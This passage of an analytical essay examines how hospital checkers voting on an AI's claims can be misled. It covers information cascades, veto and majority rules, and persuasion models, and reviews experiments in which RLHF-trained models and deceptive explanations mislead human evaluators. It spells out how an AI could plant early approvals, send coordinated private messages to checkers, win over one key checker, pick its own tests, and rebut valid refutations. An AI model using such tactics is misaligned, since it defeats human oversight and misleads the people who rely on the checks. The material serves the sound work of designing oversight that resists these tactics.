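2. If the second checker's evidence agrees with the first vote, they vote the same way. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and they flip a coin.
3. Suppose both have approved. If the claim is true, this happens with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 59.5%, where 0.15 is the chance that the second checker had unfavourable evidence and the coin came up "approve". If the claim is false, it happens with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 19.5%. The two approvals therefore make the odds about 3 to 1 that the claim is true. If the third checker's own evidence is unfavourable, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, so the claim is still 57% likely to be true. The third checker approves regardless of their own evidence.
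4. The third vote tells the fourth checker nothing, because the third checker would have approved anyway. The fourth checker is in the same position, so they approve too, and so does everyone after them. This is an information cascade. Two rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way.
5. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out, and the third checker starts again from the position of the first.

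When a claim is false, the first two votes start a cascade of mistaken approvals 19.5% of the time and a correct cascade of rejections 59.5% of the time. The other 21% of sequences start again. The share that eventually settles on the wrong answer is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. For any p, it is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

True claims end in mistaken rejection equally often. After ten votes, the chance that no cascade has started is only about 4 in 10,000.

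Every checker in this model behaves sensibly, and seeing the others' votes raises later checkers' accuracy from 70% to about 75%. But it also lowers the accuracy of a majority vote among eleven checkers from 92% to 75%. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* describes a laboratory experiment with the same pattern, in which visible votes made individuals more accurate and majorities less accurate.

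The 25% figure depends on undecided checkers flipping a coin. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, assume that undecided checkers follow their own evidence instead. The second vote then always reveals the second checker's evidence, and only 15.5% of long sequences end up wrong.

### Two planted approvals

Suppose the hospital's dosing program is faulty and the first two approvals are not honest. The AI might have invented them, or two compliant reviewers might have voted before anyone else. If the third checker believes the approvals are honest, the calculation in step 3 still applies, so the third checker approves even with evidence of a fault, and so does every later checker. The group now accepts the false claim every time instead of 25% of the time.

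A single planted approval raises the group's chance of accepting a faulty program from 25% to about 74%. The next checker approves the program 65% of the time, either because of misleading evidence or because of the coin, and this second approval starts the cascade. Otherwise the two votes cancel out and the sequence starts again, with the usual 25% chance that the group accepts the program.

An AI could get the same result by persuading an early checker. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly advise reformers to persuade community leaders first. If the best-informed person votes first, the next person has reason to copy them immediately, even if they are only slightly less accurate. So if a hospital lets its senior pharmacist vote first, the AI has only one person to convince. Having the most expert checker vote last would be safer. In the example, a later checker whose evidence is more than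 about 75% accurate would trust that evidence over the cascade.

Checkers who know that some approvals may be fake can partly protect themselves. In Poojary and Berry's model, each voter has a known probability of being a fake who always approves. Sensible voters then give approvals less weight but rejections full weight, since fakes never reject. A very small share of fakes can even reduce mistaken approvals of a bad product, from 15.5% to 13.8% when the evidence is 70% accurate.

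But this result assumes that the fakes arrive at random, whereas an AI would presumably plant its approvals at the start. Poojary and Berry's formula implies that two approvals at the start still begin a cascade if voters think that 30% of all voters are fake, and that four are needed if they think the share is 50%. The result also assumes that voters know the real share, which a checker who receives a summary of earlier votes may have no way to estimate.

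Cascades are fragile, though, because even a thousand approvals may rest on the evidence of two people. In the example, one public test pointing to a fault would make the next checker consult their own evidence again, even if such tests were only slightly more than 57% accurate. For 75% accurate evidence, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that about 81% of sequences are in the correct cascade by the thousandth person if no public evidence appears. The share rises to 86% with an average of one release of public evidence along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten. The researchers assumed that the releases are honest and independent, so ten test results written by the AI wouldn't have the same effect.

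The hospital can also hide the early votes. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people may decide better if the first several decisions stay hidden until all of them have been made. If the hospital reveals no votes until everyone has voted, it prevents the cascade entirely, but the problem of the shared report remains.

### Majority rule or a veto

The hospital could also change how many approvals it requires. Suppose three checkers each approve 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, independently, and that 30 of every 100 claims are false. Majority rule accepts about 3 of the 30 false claims and rejects about 2 of the 70 true ones. If each checker has a veto, the group accepts only about 1 false claim in every 400 claims it examines, but it rejects 19 of the 70 true ones. The veto is therefore better than majority rule if accepting a false claim is at least six times as harmful as rejecting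 a true one. This could plausibly be the case for a program that calculates doses for children, but probably not for one that schedules meetings.

In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, groups of five or seven people voted on whether noisy displays contained a signal. They did best with a simple majority and worse with stricter rules. Because of the noise, nobody could settle the question alone, and missing a signal did no particular harm. The hospital's choice differs in both respects. In Li and Hai's data from language models, choosing the number of required approvals according to the seriousness of each kind of error reduced total error, weighted by seriousness, by 13% compared with majority rule. Also accounting for correlated errors brought the reduction to 16%.

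A veto protects the hospital less when checkers share weaknesses. If three independent checkers each approve 20% of false claims, a false claim will get past all three only 0.8% of the time. But suppose the AI finds an argument that convinces everybody on 15% of false claims, and each checker independently approves 6% of the rest. Each still approves about 20% of false claims overall, but about 15% now get past all three.

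Unanimous approval can then be a worse sign than a split vote. In this example, a claim that all three checkers approve has an 8% chance of being false, compared with 1.5% for a claim that only two approve. The split vote is safer because the irresistible argument would have convinced the third checker too. Li and Hai found that this reversal can occur in their model when voters' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. An AI that saves its most persuasive arguments for false claims would produce that pattern of errors.

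Strategic reasoning may weaken a veto further. A checker's objection changes the outcome only if everyone else has approved. A checker with doubts might therefore reason that their objection matters only when all their colleagues have found the program safe, and so approve it despite the doubts. If every checker reasons this way, their votes don't reflect their evidence. *Jury Theorems* discusses a similar argument for majority votes and gives several reasons to doubt that real voters follow it. One is that the argument works only if a voter's colleagues vote sincerely, which they don't if they reason the same way. Another is that people often want to express their honest opinion whatever effect it has.

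### When one checker can prove the fault

All these voting rules depend on the number of objections, not the evidence for them. But sometimes a checker can prove that a claim is false. The programmer might open the same child's record on two screens, save both changes and show everyone the wrong dose. The pharmacist could confirm that the dose is wrong without reading any code.

Suppose each of eleven checkers independently has a 20% chance of finding a fault in a program, and approves the program otherwise. A majority rejects the program only if at least six find the fault, which happens about 1% of the time. If anyone who finds the fault can prove it to the rest, only one needs to find it, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%.

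Letting any one checker veto a program would catch the same faults, but it would also block sound programs when a checker objects by mistake. If each of the eleven checkers wrongly objects to 10% of sound programs, 69% of sound programs will get at least one objection and be blocked. If the other checkers can test each objection and recognise 95% of the mistaken ones, the hospital blocks only about 5% of sound programs.

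Diverse expertise is also much less valuable without this kind of rule. Suppose each fault falls within the field of one of the hospital's three specialists, who has a 60% chance of finding it, while the other two have no chance. Majority rule would never catch a fault, because the specialist who found it would always be outvoted two to one. If the specialist who finds a fault can prove it, the group catches 60% of faults.

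Optimists about group checking usually assume that the checkers know different things and that one of them can find a refutation the others can confirm. Pessimists assume that the checkers share weaknesses and can see each other's votes, or that the question requires an overall judgment that no single finding can settle. For example, one counterexample can refute the claim "This program never gives a wrong dose", but not the claim "The new dosing policy is better on balance". A group checking the second claim is closer to Condorcet's voters.

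Even for claims of the first kind, proof doesn't remove shared blind spots. If 15% of faults were impossible for any checker to find, but each checker still had a 20% chance of catching a fault on average, the eleven checkers in the example would catch about 81% of faults instead of 91%. No larger group could catch more than 85%.

The AI may also rebut a correct refutation, for instance by saying that the two-screen test used an outdated copy of the program. Suppose such rebuttals lead the group to dismiss each refutation half the time. If the group accepts or dismisses each refutation independently, the eleven checkers still catch 69% of faults. If one rebuttal works against either all the refutations or none, they catch 46%. The result then depends on whether the other checkers repeat the test or rely on the AI's account of it, and on whether the checker who found the fault can reach them.

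## One AI and several checkers: models of public and private messages

The voting models took each checker's evidence as given. But the hospital's AI partly controls that evidence, because it writes the report, may choose which tests to run and may answer each checker separately. Economists model this kind of situation as a sender who wants a particular decision and receivers who make it. The senders they had in mind were mostly prosecutors, lobbyists and politicians. The receivers in these models reason without mistakes, but as a group they can still make very bad decisions.

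### Persuading one checker who reasons correctly

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can still get 60% of defendants convicted.

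The same numbers apply to an AI's claims. Suppose that 30 of every 100 claims are valid, and that a checker approves any claim she thinks is at least 50% likely to be valid. With no evidence she rejects everything, and with complete evidence she approves 30 claims. The AI gets the most approvals with a test that passes every valid claim and three in seven invalid ones. Then 30 valid claims and 30 invalid ones pass. The checker knows these rates, so a pass raises her belief to exactly 50%, and she approves all 60.

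Correct reasoning requires only that the checker's beliefs average out to the 30% she started with. They do, because 60% of the time she thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and 40% of the time she thinks it has no chance. The AI gains by making a failed test conclusive and a passed test barely convincing. The checker gains nothing, since she is right about 70 claims in 100, the same number as if she had rejected them all without reading them.

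### Three checkers and a majority vote

*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) extends this example to a committee of three in which two votes are enough. All three members want the right decision, start from the same 30% belief and vote according to their own belief. If the AI sends one public message, they all end up with the same belief, so the AI can still win at most 60% of the time.

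Private messages don't automatically help the AI. If it runs a separate biased test for each checker, with the same odds as before and independent results, the majority approves only about 58% of claims. *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) also presents a committee model in which the sender never does better with private messages than with public ones. In the three-checker example, the AI does better when it coordinates the private messages.

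| Claims out of every 100 | Who gets a favourable message | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 valid | All three checkers | Approve |
| 45 invalid | Two checkers, chosen at random | Approve |
| 25 invalid | Nobody | Reject |

Each checker gets a favourable message for all 30 valid claims and for two-thirds (30) of the 45 invalid ones. A claim with a favourable message therefore still has a 50% chance of being valid, and the checker still approves it. But the group now accepts 75% of claims instead of 60%, including 64% of all invalid claims instead of 43%.

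The AI can mislead the group about more claims with private messages than with public ones. Each checker will tolerate at most 30 false favourable messages per 100 claims, because with any more she would stop trusting them. The AI can therefore send 90 across three checkers. A public message reaches all three, so the AI can mislead the group about 30 invalid claims. With private messages, it can send false messages to only two checkers per claim, which is enough for a majority, and mislead the group about 45. The group is then right about only 55 claims in 100, so it would do better to reject every claim without listening to the AI.

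### What happens when checkers compare messages

If the three checkers show each other their messages, this design fails. Valid claims always produce three favourable messages, so a single unfavourable one proves that the claim is invalid. The group then approves only the 30 valid claims.

Even if only the programmer and the pharmacist compare messages, far fewer invalid claims pass. In 30 of the 45 dangerous cases, one of them has the unfavourable message. Both then reject the claim, and the security engineer's vote isn't enough to pass it, leaving only 15 invalid claims that pass.

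An AI that expected this would change its messages. If all the checkers share everything, private messages work as one public message, so the AI can return to the design that wins 60%. The same is true if only the programmer and the pharmacist share everything, because they then hold the same belief and cast the two deciding votes. Comparing messages therefore lowers the acceptance of invalid claims from 64% to 43%, not to zero, when the AI adapts. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) covers arrangements between fully public and fully private messages. In these arrangements, too, the sender is limited in how far it can push two receivers' beliefs apart when one sees everything the other sees.

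### Asking when a vote would matter

A checker acting alone can also defeat the three-checker design by asking when her vote would change the result. If the claim is valid, the other two also have favourable messages and will approve it without her. Her vote decides the outcome only if exactly one of the others approves, which happens only when the claim is invalid. So she should reject it, even though her message is favourable. Economists call this the swing voter's curse. But if all three checkers reason this way, they also reject the 30 valid claims.

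Kerman and colleagues work out how the sender should respond. It convinces one more voter than it needs, so that no single vote ever matters and nobody has a reason to depart from their own belief. With three checkers this means convincing all of them, which brings the AI back to 60%. Larger groups give it more room. If v is the share of valid claims, n the number of checkers and k the number of votes required, the AI can get this share of all claims accepted, up to a maximum of 100%:

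- v(n + k) / k, if checkers simply follow their own beliefs;
- v(n + k + 1) / (k + 1), if they also ask when their vote would matter and the rule is not unanimity.

With 30% of claims valid and a simple majority, the formulas give these rates of false acceptance.

| Number of checkers | Invalid claims accepted: one public message | Private messages, checkers follow their own beliefs | Private messages, checkers also ask when their vote matters |
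|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 64% | 43% |
| 5 | 43% | 71% | 54% |
| 11 | 43% | 79% | 67% |
| 101 | 43% | 85% | 83% |

In Condorcet's theorem, a larger group of competent voters is more accurate, but here it is less accurate because the AI has to mislead a smaller share of the members to get a majority. A majority of three is two-thirds of the group, while a majority of 101 is barely more than half.

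A unanimity rule removes the AI's advantage from private messages, because the AI must then convince everyone, and the best it can do is 60% for a group of any size. The rule would also expose the three-checker design if the AI didn't expect the rule, because under that design every two-to-one vote approves an invalid claim and every unanimous approval is correct. But when an argument persuades everybody, unanimous approval is the more suspicious result, as the voting models showed. The hospital can't tell from the vote count which of these two situations it is in.

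### Checkers with different standards

The three checkers so far are interchangeable, but it may take different things to convince a real programmer and a real pharmacist. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) applies a model by Arieli and Babichenko in which voters can differ, and each cares about the truth and their own vote but not about how the others vote. The sender commits to a signal, and everyone starts from the same known probabilities. Under these assumptions, the sender can do just as well by privately recommending a vote to each voter, as long as each voter has reason to follow the recommendation.

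*Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an extreme example with seven voters and a simple majority, in which the sender's candidate always wins if messages are private and never wins if they are public. Public messages fail because no single belief would make four of the seven voters prefer this candidate. Private messages can give voters different beliefs, so that at least four of them always vote for the candidate.

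Public messages don't fully protect a divided group either. Another paper called *Persuading Voters*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies a sender who can use only a public signal, under voting rules that don't require unanimity. The sender can design the signal so that different results persuade different majorities. One test result might convince the programmer and the security engineer, and another might convince the security engineer and the pharmacist. Under simple majority rule, the sender's influence may leave more than half of the voters worse off.

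*Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies a majority vote in which people lose something by voting for the sender's proposal, and some lose more than others. In the hospital, signing an approval might put a pharmacist's licence at risk but have little effect on a programmer. When the proposal is wrong, the sender's best private messages win support more often from voters with less to lose than from those with more to lose. These messages get the proposal adopted more often than public messages would. But the 2018 version reports that the sender can't make adoption certain if no voter would approve the proposal when deciding alone and without persuasion.

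### Turning careful reasoning against the voters

Asking when a vote matters helped the three checkers, but Heese and Lauermann (2021) prove in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* that a sender can exploit this habit. Their voters decide by simple majority, have private preferences, and vote as if their own vote will break a tie. In the main theorem, they also have some independent evidence. Without a sender, a large electorate of this kind almost always chooses as if it knew the truth. With suitable private messages, the sender can get any outcome it wants with near certainty, even if it wants the wrong one every time. The voters' behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that no voter would do better by being the only one to vote differently.

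The same method works with 15 voters. In Heese and Lauermann's example, a proposal has a one-third chance of being right, and the voters have no other evidence. Their standards vary, so about 40% of them would approve a proposal if they all thought it had a 40% chance of being right. Without any message, a majority would approve about 9% of the time. The scheme works as follows, with the sender's two messages labelled "green" and "grey".

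1. Most of the time, all 15 voters get the green message, whether the proposal is right or wrong.
2. Occasionally almost everyone gets the grey message, which leaves the voters divided. If the proposal is wrong, all of them get grey. If it is right, a stray green message may reach somebody.
3. A voter with a green message asks when her vote would break a tie. A tie is likely only when most of the others have grey messages, and in that situation green goes out only if the proposal is right. So she approves.
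4. Everyone else with a green message reasons the same way. The proposal passes more than 80% of the time, although a green message by itself is weak evidence that the proposal is wrong.

Voters who followed their own beliefs would be safe, because after a green message the proposal is still only about 30% likely to be right. Voters who compared messages would also be safe, because they would see that all 15 were green and realise there would be no tie. Thinking about ties therefore protects a group against one design but exposes it to another, while comparing messages protects it against both.

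The same messages also allow a second equilibrium, in which a large electorate gets the right answer. But Heese and Lauermann show that voters who start from almost any other voting pattern and keep adjusting to each other end up close to the manipulated equilibrium. The sender doesn't need to know the voters' preferences in detail, since the same design works for many electorates.

### Winning over a key member

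Comparing messages is less useful if only one checker has examined the evidence. In *Consensus building* (2007), Caillaud and Tirole study a sponsor who needs a committee's unanimous approval for a project and controls which members get a detailed report. The report is genuine, but reading it takes effort. Each member stands to gain or lose from the project, and their interests overlap but are not identical.

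Suppose a member gains 1 from a good outcome, loses 1 from a bad one, and loses 0.2 by reading the report. Without the report, she will approve the project if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to suit her. If she is offered the report, she will read it only when her estimate is between 20% and 80%. Now suppose the new program has a 40% chance of suiting the pharmacist, a 30% chance of suiting the programmer, and a 24% chance of suiting both. Neither would approve it without reading the report. If both read the report, the program passes 24% of the time.

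The AI can do better by giving the report only to the pharmacist. She approves 40% of the time. When she does, the programmer works out that the program has a 60% chance (24/40) of suiting him too, so he approves without reading anything. The program therefore passes 40% of the time, but in 16 of every 40 passes it doesn't suit the programmer. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. It differs from an information cascade, where people ignore their own evidence, because the programmer has no evidence of his own.

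An AI that wants a group to approve a project should persuade a checker who is open-minded enough to read its report and whose interests are close enough to the others' for her approval to sway them. Its biggest supporter is less useful, because somebody who is already 90% confident won't bother to read the report, so her colleagues learn nothing from her approval. Adding a checker with a veto can even make approval more likely, because a sceptic who would have rejected the project on her own may follow a colleague she trusts.

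Letting the members talk or pass the report around doesn't necessarily stop this. Once the pharmacist knows that the program suits her, she wants it approved as much as the AI does, and has no reason to urge the programmer to look closer. Caillaud and Tirole call this result fragile. If the report left her unsure, she might want a second opinion and pass it on. That is probably closer to the hospital's situation, where one careful reading could easily miss the fault with simultaneous edits. The sponsor also wants as few people as possible to investigate, while the members generally want more investigation, so the hospital could reasonably insist that every checker read the evidence.

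### Claims that nobody can verify

All these senders provide some kind of evidence, but the sender in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) only talks. It knows the truth, faces no penalty for lying, and makes claims that nobody can verify. The two audiences don't vote, and each chooses its own action.

Suppose an AI has rewritten part of a program. It wants credit from a manager, who values large changes, and quick approval from an engineer, who reviews small changes less strictly. In private, it would tell the manager that the change was large and the engineer that it was small, whatever the truth. Both know this, so neither believes it. In public, it has to tell them both the same thing. Let v be what the AI gains with the manager by telling the truth instead of lying, and w what it gains with the engineer. Either can be negative. The AI will be honest with the manager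 in private only if v is at least zero whether the change is large or small, and the same condition on w applies to the engineer. To be honest in public, it needs only v + w to be at least zero in both cases. If credit matters more when the change really is large, and quick approval matters more when it really is small, the AI tells the truth in public even though it would have lied to each of them in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

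So if the AI would be honest with each audience in private, it would also be honest with both in public. If it would be honest with only one of them in private, speaking to both at once may make it honest with the other too, or a strong temptation to lie to one may make it less honest with both. People may write less honest letters of recommendation, for example, if they know that the candidate will read them. A hospital that made every message public could lose some useful private advice.

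In *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2008) reach a related result in a more general model, where public messages can be informative if private messages can inform both audiences. But *Lobbying with two audiences* shows that when the sender can prove what it says, mutual discipline cannot occur, and the sender may reveal everything to each audience in private but not in public.

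### Whether an AI can bind itself

Under cheap talk, an AI that wants the three checkers' approval whether or not a claim is valid will always say "valid". Checkers who know this learn nothing from the message, so they keep their 30% estimate and reject every claim. The AI can win 60% or 75% of the votes only with commitment, meaning that it fixes a rule for how its messages depend on the truth before it knows the truth, and cannot change that rule afterwards.

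Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is often realistic. American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and medical researchers have to register their trials in advance. A hospital could similarly require the AI to register its test plans, and could keep logs that the AI cannot edit. But the prosecutor in their example reports every result honestly and still wins 60% of cases, because he chose the investigation. Forcing the AI to publish all its test results is therefore not enough if it also chooses the tests.

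Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the sender's official procedure produces the message with some probability, and otherwise the sender substitutes any message it likes. We can apply this to a single checker in the running example. If the AI substitutes a favourable message no more than three times in seven, it can make the official procedure stricter and still win approval 60% of the time. If it substitutes one more often than that, no favourable message can raise the checker's belief to 50%, so she rejects everything. For larger electorates, Heese and Lauermann prove that their sender needs almost no commitment.

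The sender in the basic model also knows the receiver's starting beliefs. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) relaxes this assumption with a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. An AI that learns from approval rates would be in a similar position.

The more worrying assumption for the hospital is that the checkers know how the AI designed its messages. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no way of communicating gives the sender more than full commitment does, so the AI can get at most 60% of claims approved by a single checker who reasons correctly and knows how its messages were designed. But suppose the checker thinks that invalid claims pass the AI's test three times in seven, when they always pass. She then approves all 100 claims, 70 of which are invalid.

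Checkers could try to learn this from past claims whose truth the hospital has since established. The hospital would have to compare all three checkers' records to detect the coordinated private messages, because each checker alone would find that half of her favourable messages were correct, as with a public message. A checker who asks when her vote matters also needs to know the design, because she must work out which messages her colleagues probably received. Comparing messages requires less knowledge. If the AI has told the pharmacist that a claim is sound and the programmer that it isn't, they can see that something is wrong without knowing any probabilities. Comparing messages won't reveal a contradiction if the AI has told all three the same falsehood.

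## Experiments in which people judge whether an AI's answer is right

The checkers in the persuasion models reason without mistakes, and most of them know how the AI designed its messages. Real checkers have a few minutes, some knowledge of the subject and whatever the AI has written. Experimenters can measure how often real checkers approve wrong answers by using questions whose answers are already known. Nearly all of these experiments test people one at a time, so they measure the accuracy of a single checker, which was an assumption in the voting models, but provide much less evidence about what a group would decide.

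### Training a model on approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether people judge a language model's answers less accurately after RLHF than before. In their reading task, the model received a question about a story or article of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), chose one of two possible answers, and argued for it. Three to five people who had read the text without a time limit determined the correct answer. In their programming task, the model wrote a short Python program to solve a puzzle, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of that puzzle's tests (34 on average).

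For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes per question, with the text on the screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model, so the people who remained were probably more careful than average.

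RLHF needs a reward that stands in for human approval, and the experiment used three:

- For reading, one reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question.
- A second reward model for reading learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one.
- For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that students typically tried only two or three simple inputs per program.

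Training barely changed how often the models were right. The reading model stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing between two answers. But people approved its answers more often and got worse at spotting the wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | False acceptances, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
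| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong answers to the same question. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time after the model's training. They did not do much better than chance before it either, and an obvious reason is the time limit, since reading the text alone would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed.

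Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result isn't explained by a few unusually gullible people. Nor did they try less hard. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

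The evaluators' written reasons show how training changed the models' answers. The untrained reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which people noticed. After training, its arguments consistently supported one answer, using invented statistics or selected quotations. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so students couldn't follow the logic and relied on their own tests. In several cases, a faulty program passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3% but would usually have failed a student's first test.

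### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup may explain a significant part of these findings. They had planned to build on the experiment and found the bugs when they ran its code.

In the reading task, the reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument they were scoring. Without the text, they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The model in training saw only about the first 480 tokens of the text. In a test by the critics, GPT-4o, another language model, rated about 88% of these openings as containing too little information to settle the question. A model with so little information can hardly learn to answer correctly, and can only guess and make the guess sound good. When the critics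 reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then fixed one of the three setups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model that could handle it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward and reached 72% after training, compared with about 50% in the original.

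The missing text may not be the whole explanation. When the critics cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy fell back to around chance. However, the model no longer earned more reward while becoming less accurate, so the newer model or the instruction to reason first must also have mattered. The critics didn't have the computing budget to test the two separately. The original effect seems to depend on details that a developer might easily change.

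The programming result is more credible. The critics found that the setup cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they didn't rerun that experiment.

They also accept that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions. But they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, where developers pay people to rate outputs.

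The original team stood by its claim. It replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design, because real evaluators can't check a long text for every answer either, and that nobody had instructed the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. It added that cutting off long texts is common in RLHF software. The critics point out that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. Their complaint is fair, because the paper's main claim is that the effect arises under standard training.

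This dispute weakens the claim about training more than it weakens the measurements of people. Whatever caused the models to write as they did, people with the text in front of them accepted one model's wrong answers much more often than another's. The more misleading model had usually not been given enough of the text to determine the answer. Nobody has shown the repaired model's answers to human checkers. It makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes could be easier or harder to catch.

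*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence of a link between approval and misleading language. It reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In one set of tests, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). But satisfaction ratings don't measure whether anyone mistook a wrong answer for a right one.

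### When the AI explains a wrong answer

Other researchers do no training and instead give people a wrong answer with an explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers checked facts with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. The workers relied too much on the explanations when they were wrong.

An explanation consists of a verdict and an argument, and either could mislead people. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of a verdict alone with that of a verdict plus an argument. They recruited 589 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI, and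 could then change the rating. The researchers describe no time limit. One group of 289 saw only a label, "this is true" or "this is false". The other 300 also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. About half of the feedback in both groups was deliberately wrong.

A wrong label from an AI, with no explanation, raised belief in false headlines (regression coefficient 0.71 on the five-point scale) and lowered belief in true ones (−1.72). Adding an explanation raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72. The label alone therefore accounts for about 70% of the combined effect in both cases.

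Danry and colleagues also found that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison was not in their registered plan, and the difference may simply reflect people's starting ratings. Someone who already suspects that a headline is false has less room to change their rating when an AI agrees than when it disagrees.

Scoring well on a test of careful thinking gave people no detectable protection against deceptive explanations. People who said they knew a lot about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. This is a concern for plans that rely on specialists, although the participants rated their own knowledge and may have overrated it. Faulty logic made the explanations somewhat less persuasive. People believed false headlines less when the stated reason would not have supported the verdict even if it were true,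 but the difference for true headlines was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), about 600 more people rated trivia statements, but the published results cover only the headlines.

GPT-3 wrote arguments for the wrong side because the researchers instructed it to, and they kept only its better explanations. In ordinary use, a model's explanation supports the answer it produced. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested that situation with 320 people from Prolific in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. They saw a short table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of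 the time. One group saw only the prediction. Three other groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive depending on the group. Most people finished all 26 cases and a questionnaire within 20 minutes, which is less than a minute per case.

Marusich and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the four groups, though they had expected persuasive explanations to make people less accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the increase was nearly significant for the persuasive style. The extreme style had less effect, perhaps because people distrusted it. In an additional analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers found that much of the extra reliance was on predictions that were wrong.

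Accuracy can stay the same while false acceptance rises, as a formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes clear. A person first forms their own answer and then sees the AI's. Suppose the person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a. Let H be the chance that a mistaken person accepts correct advice, and F the chance that a person who was right accepts wrong advice. Then

final accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)aH.

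The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where the person correctly resists the AI, and the third covers cases where the AI corrects the person. With p = 60%, a = 70%, H = 60% and F = 30%, final accuracy is about 71%. Suppose better-sounding explanations raise H to 70% and F to 46%. Accuracy is still about 71%, but if there are only two possible answers, people now accept 68% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 58%. The hospital's release decision depends on that share, and a study that reported only accuracy would not show the change.

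Two differences between the experiments could account for explanations doing more harm in the one with headlines. Marusich and colleagues told people after every case whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to learn when to distrust the AI. Their participants also had facts about each case to weigh, while the people judging headlines had little except the headline and what the AI told them. The hospital's checkers have code and test results to look at, but they may not find out for months whether they were right.

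### Whether different checkers fail on the same answers

Almost everyone in these experiments was a freelancer, a student or an online participant, working alone for a small payment. The hospital's specialists would know more and have more time, but they would also have harder claims to check. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary their evaluators' ability. The AI also made its case only once. In a conversation it could answer objections, and in a debate a second AI could raise them.

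Even if the checkers were typical, the hospital couldn't predict how well a group would do from their average error rate, because a majority vote can't correct mistakes that most checkers share. An experimenter could measure how many mistakes are shared by having many people judge the same answers and reporting the results for each answer.

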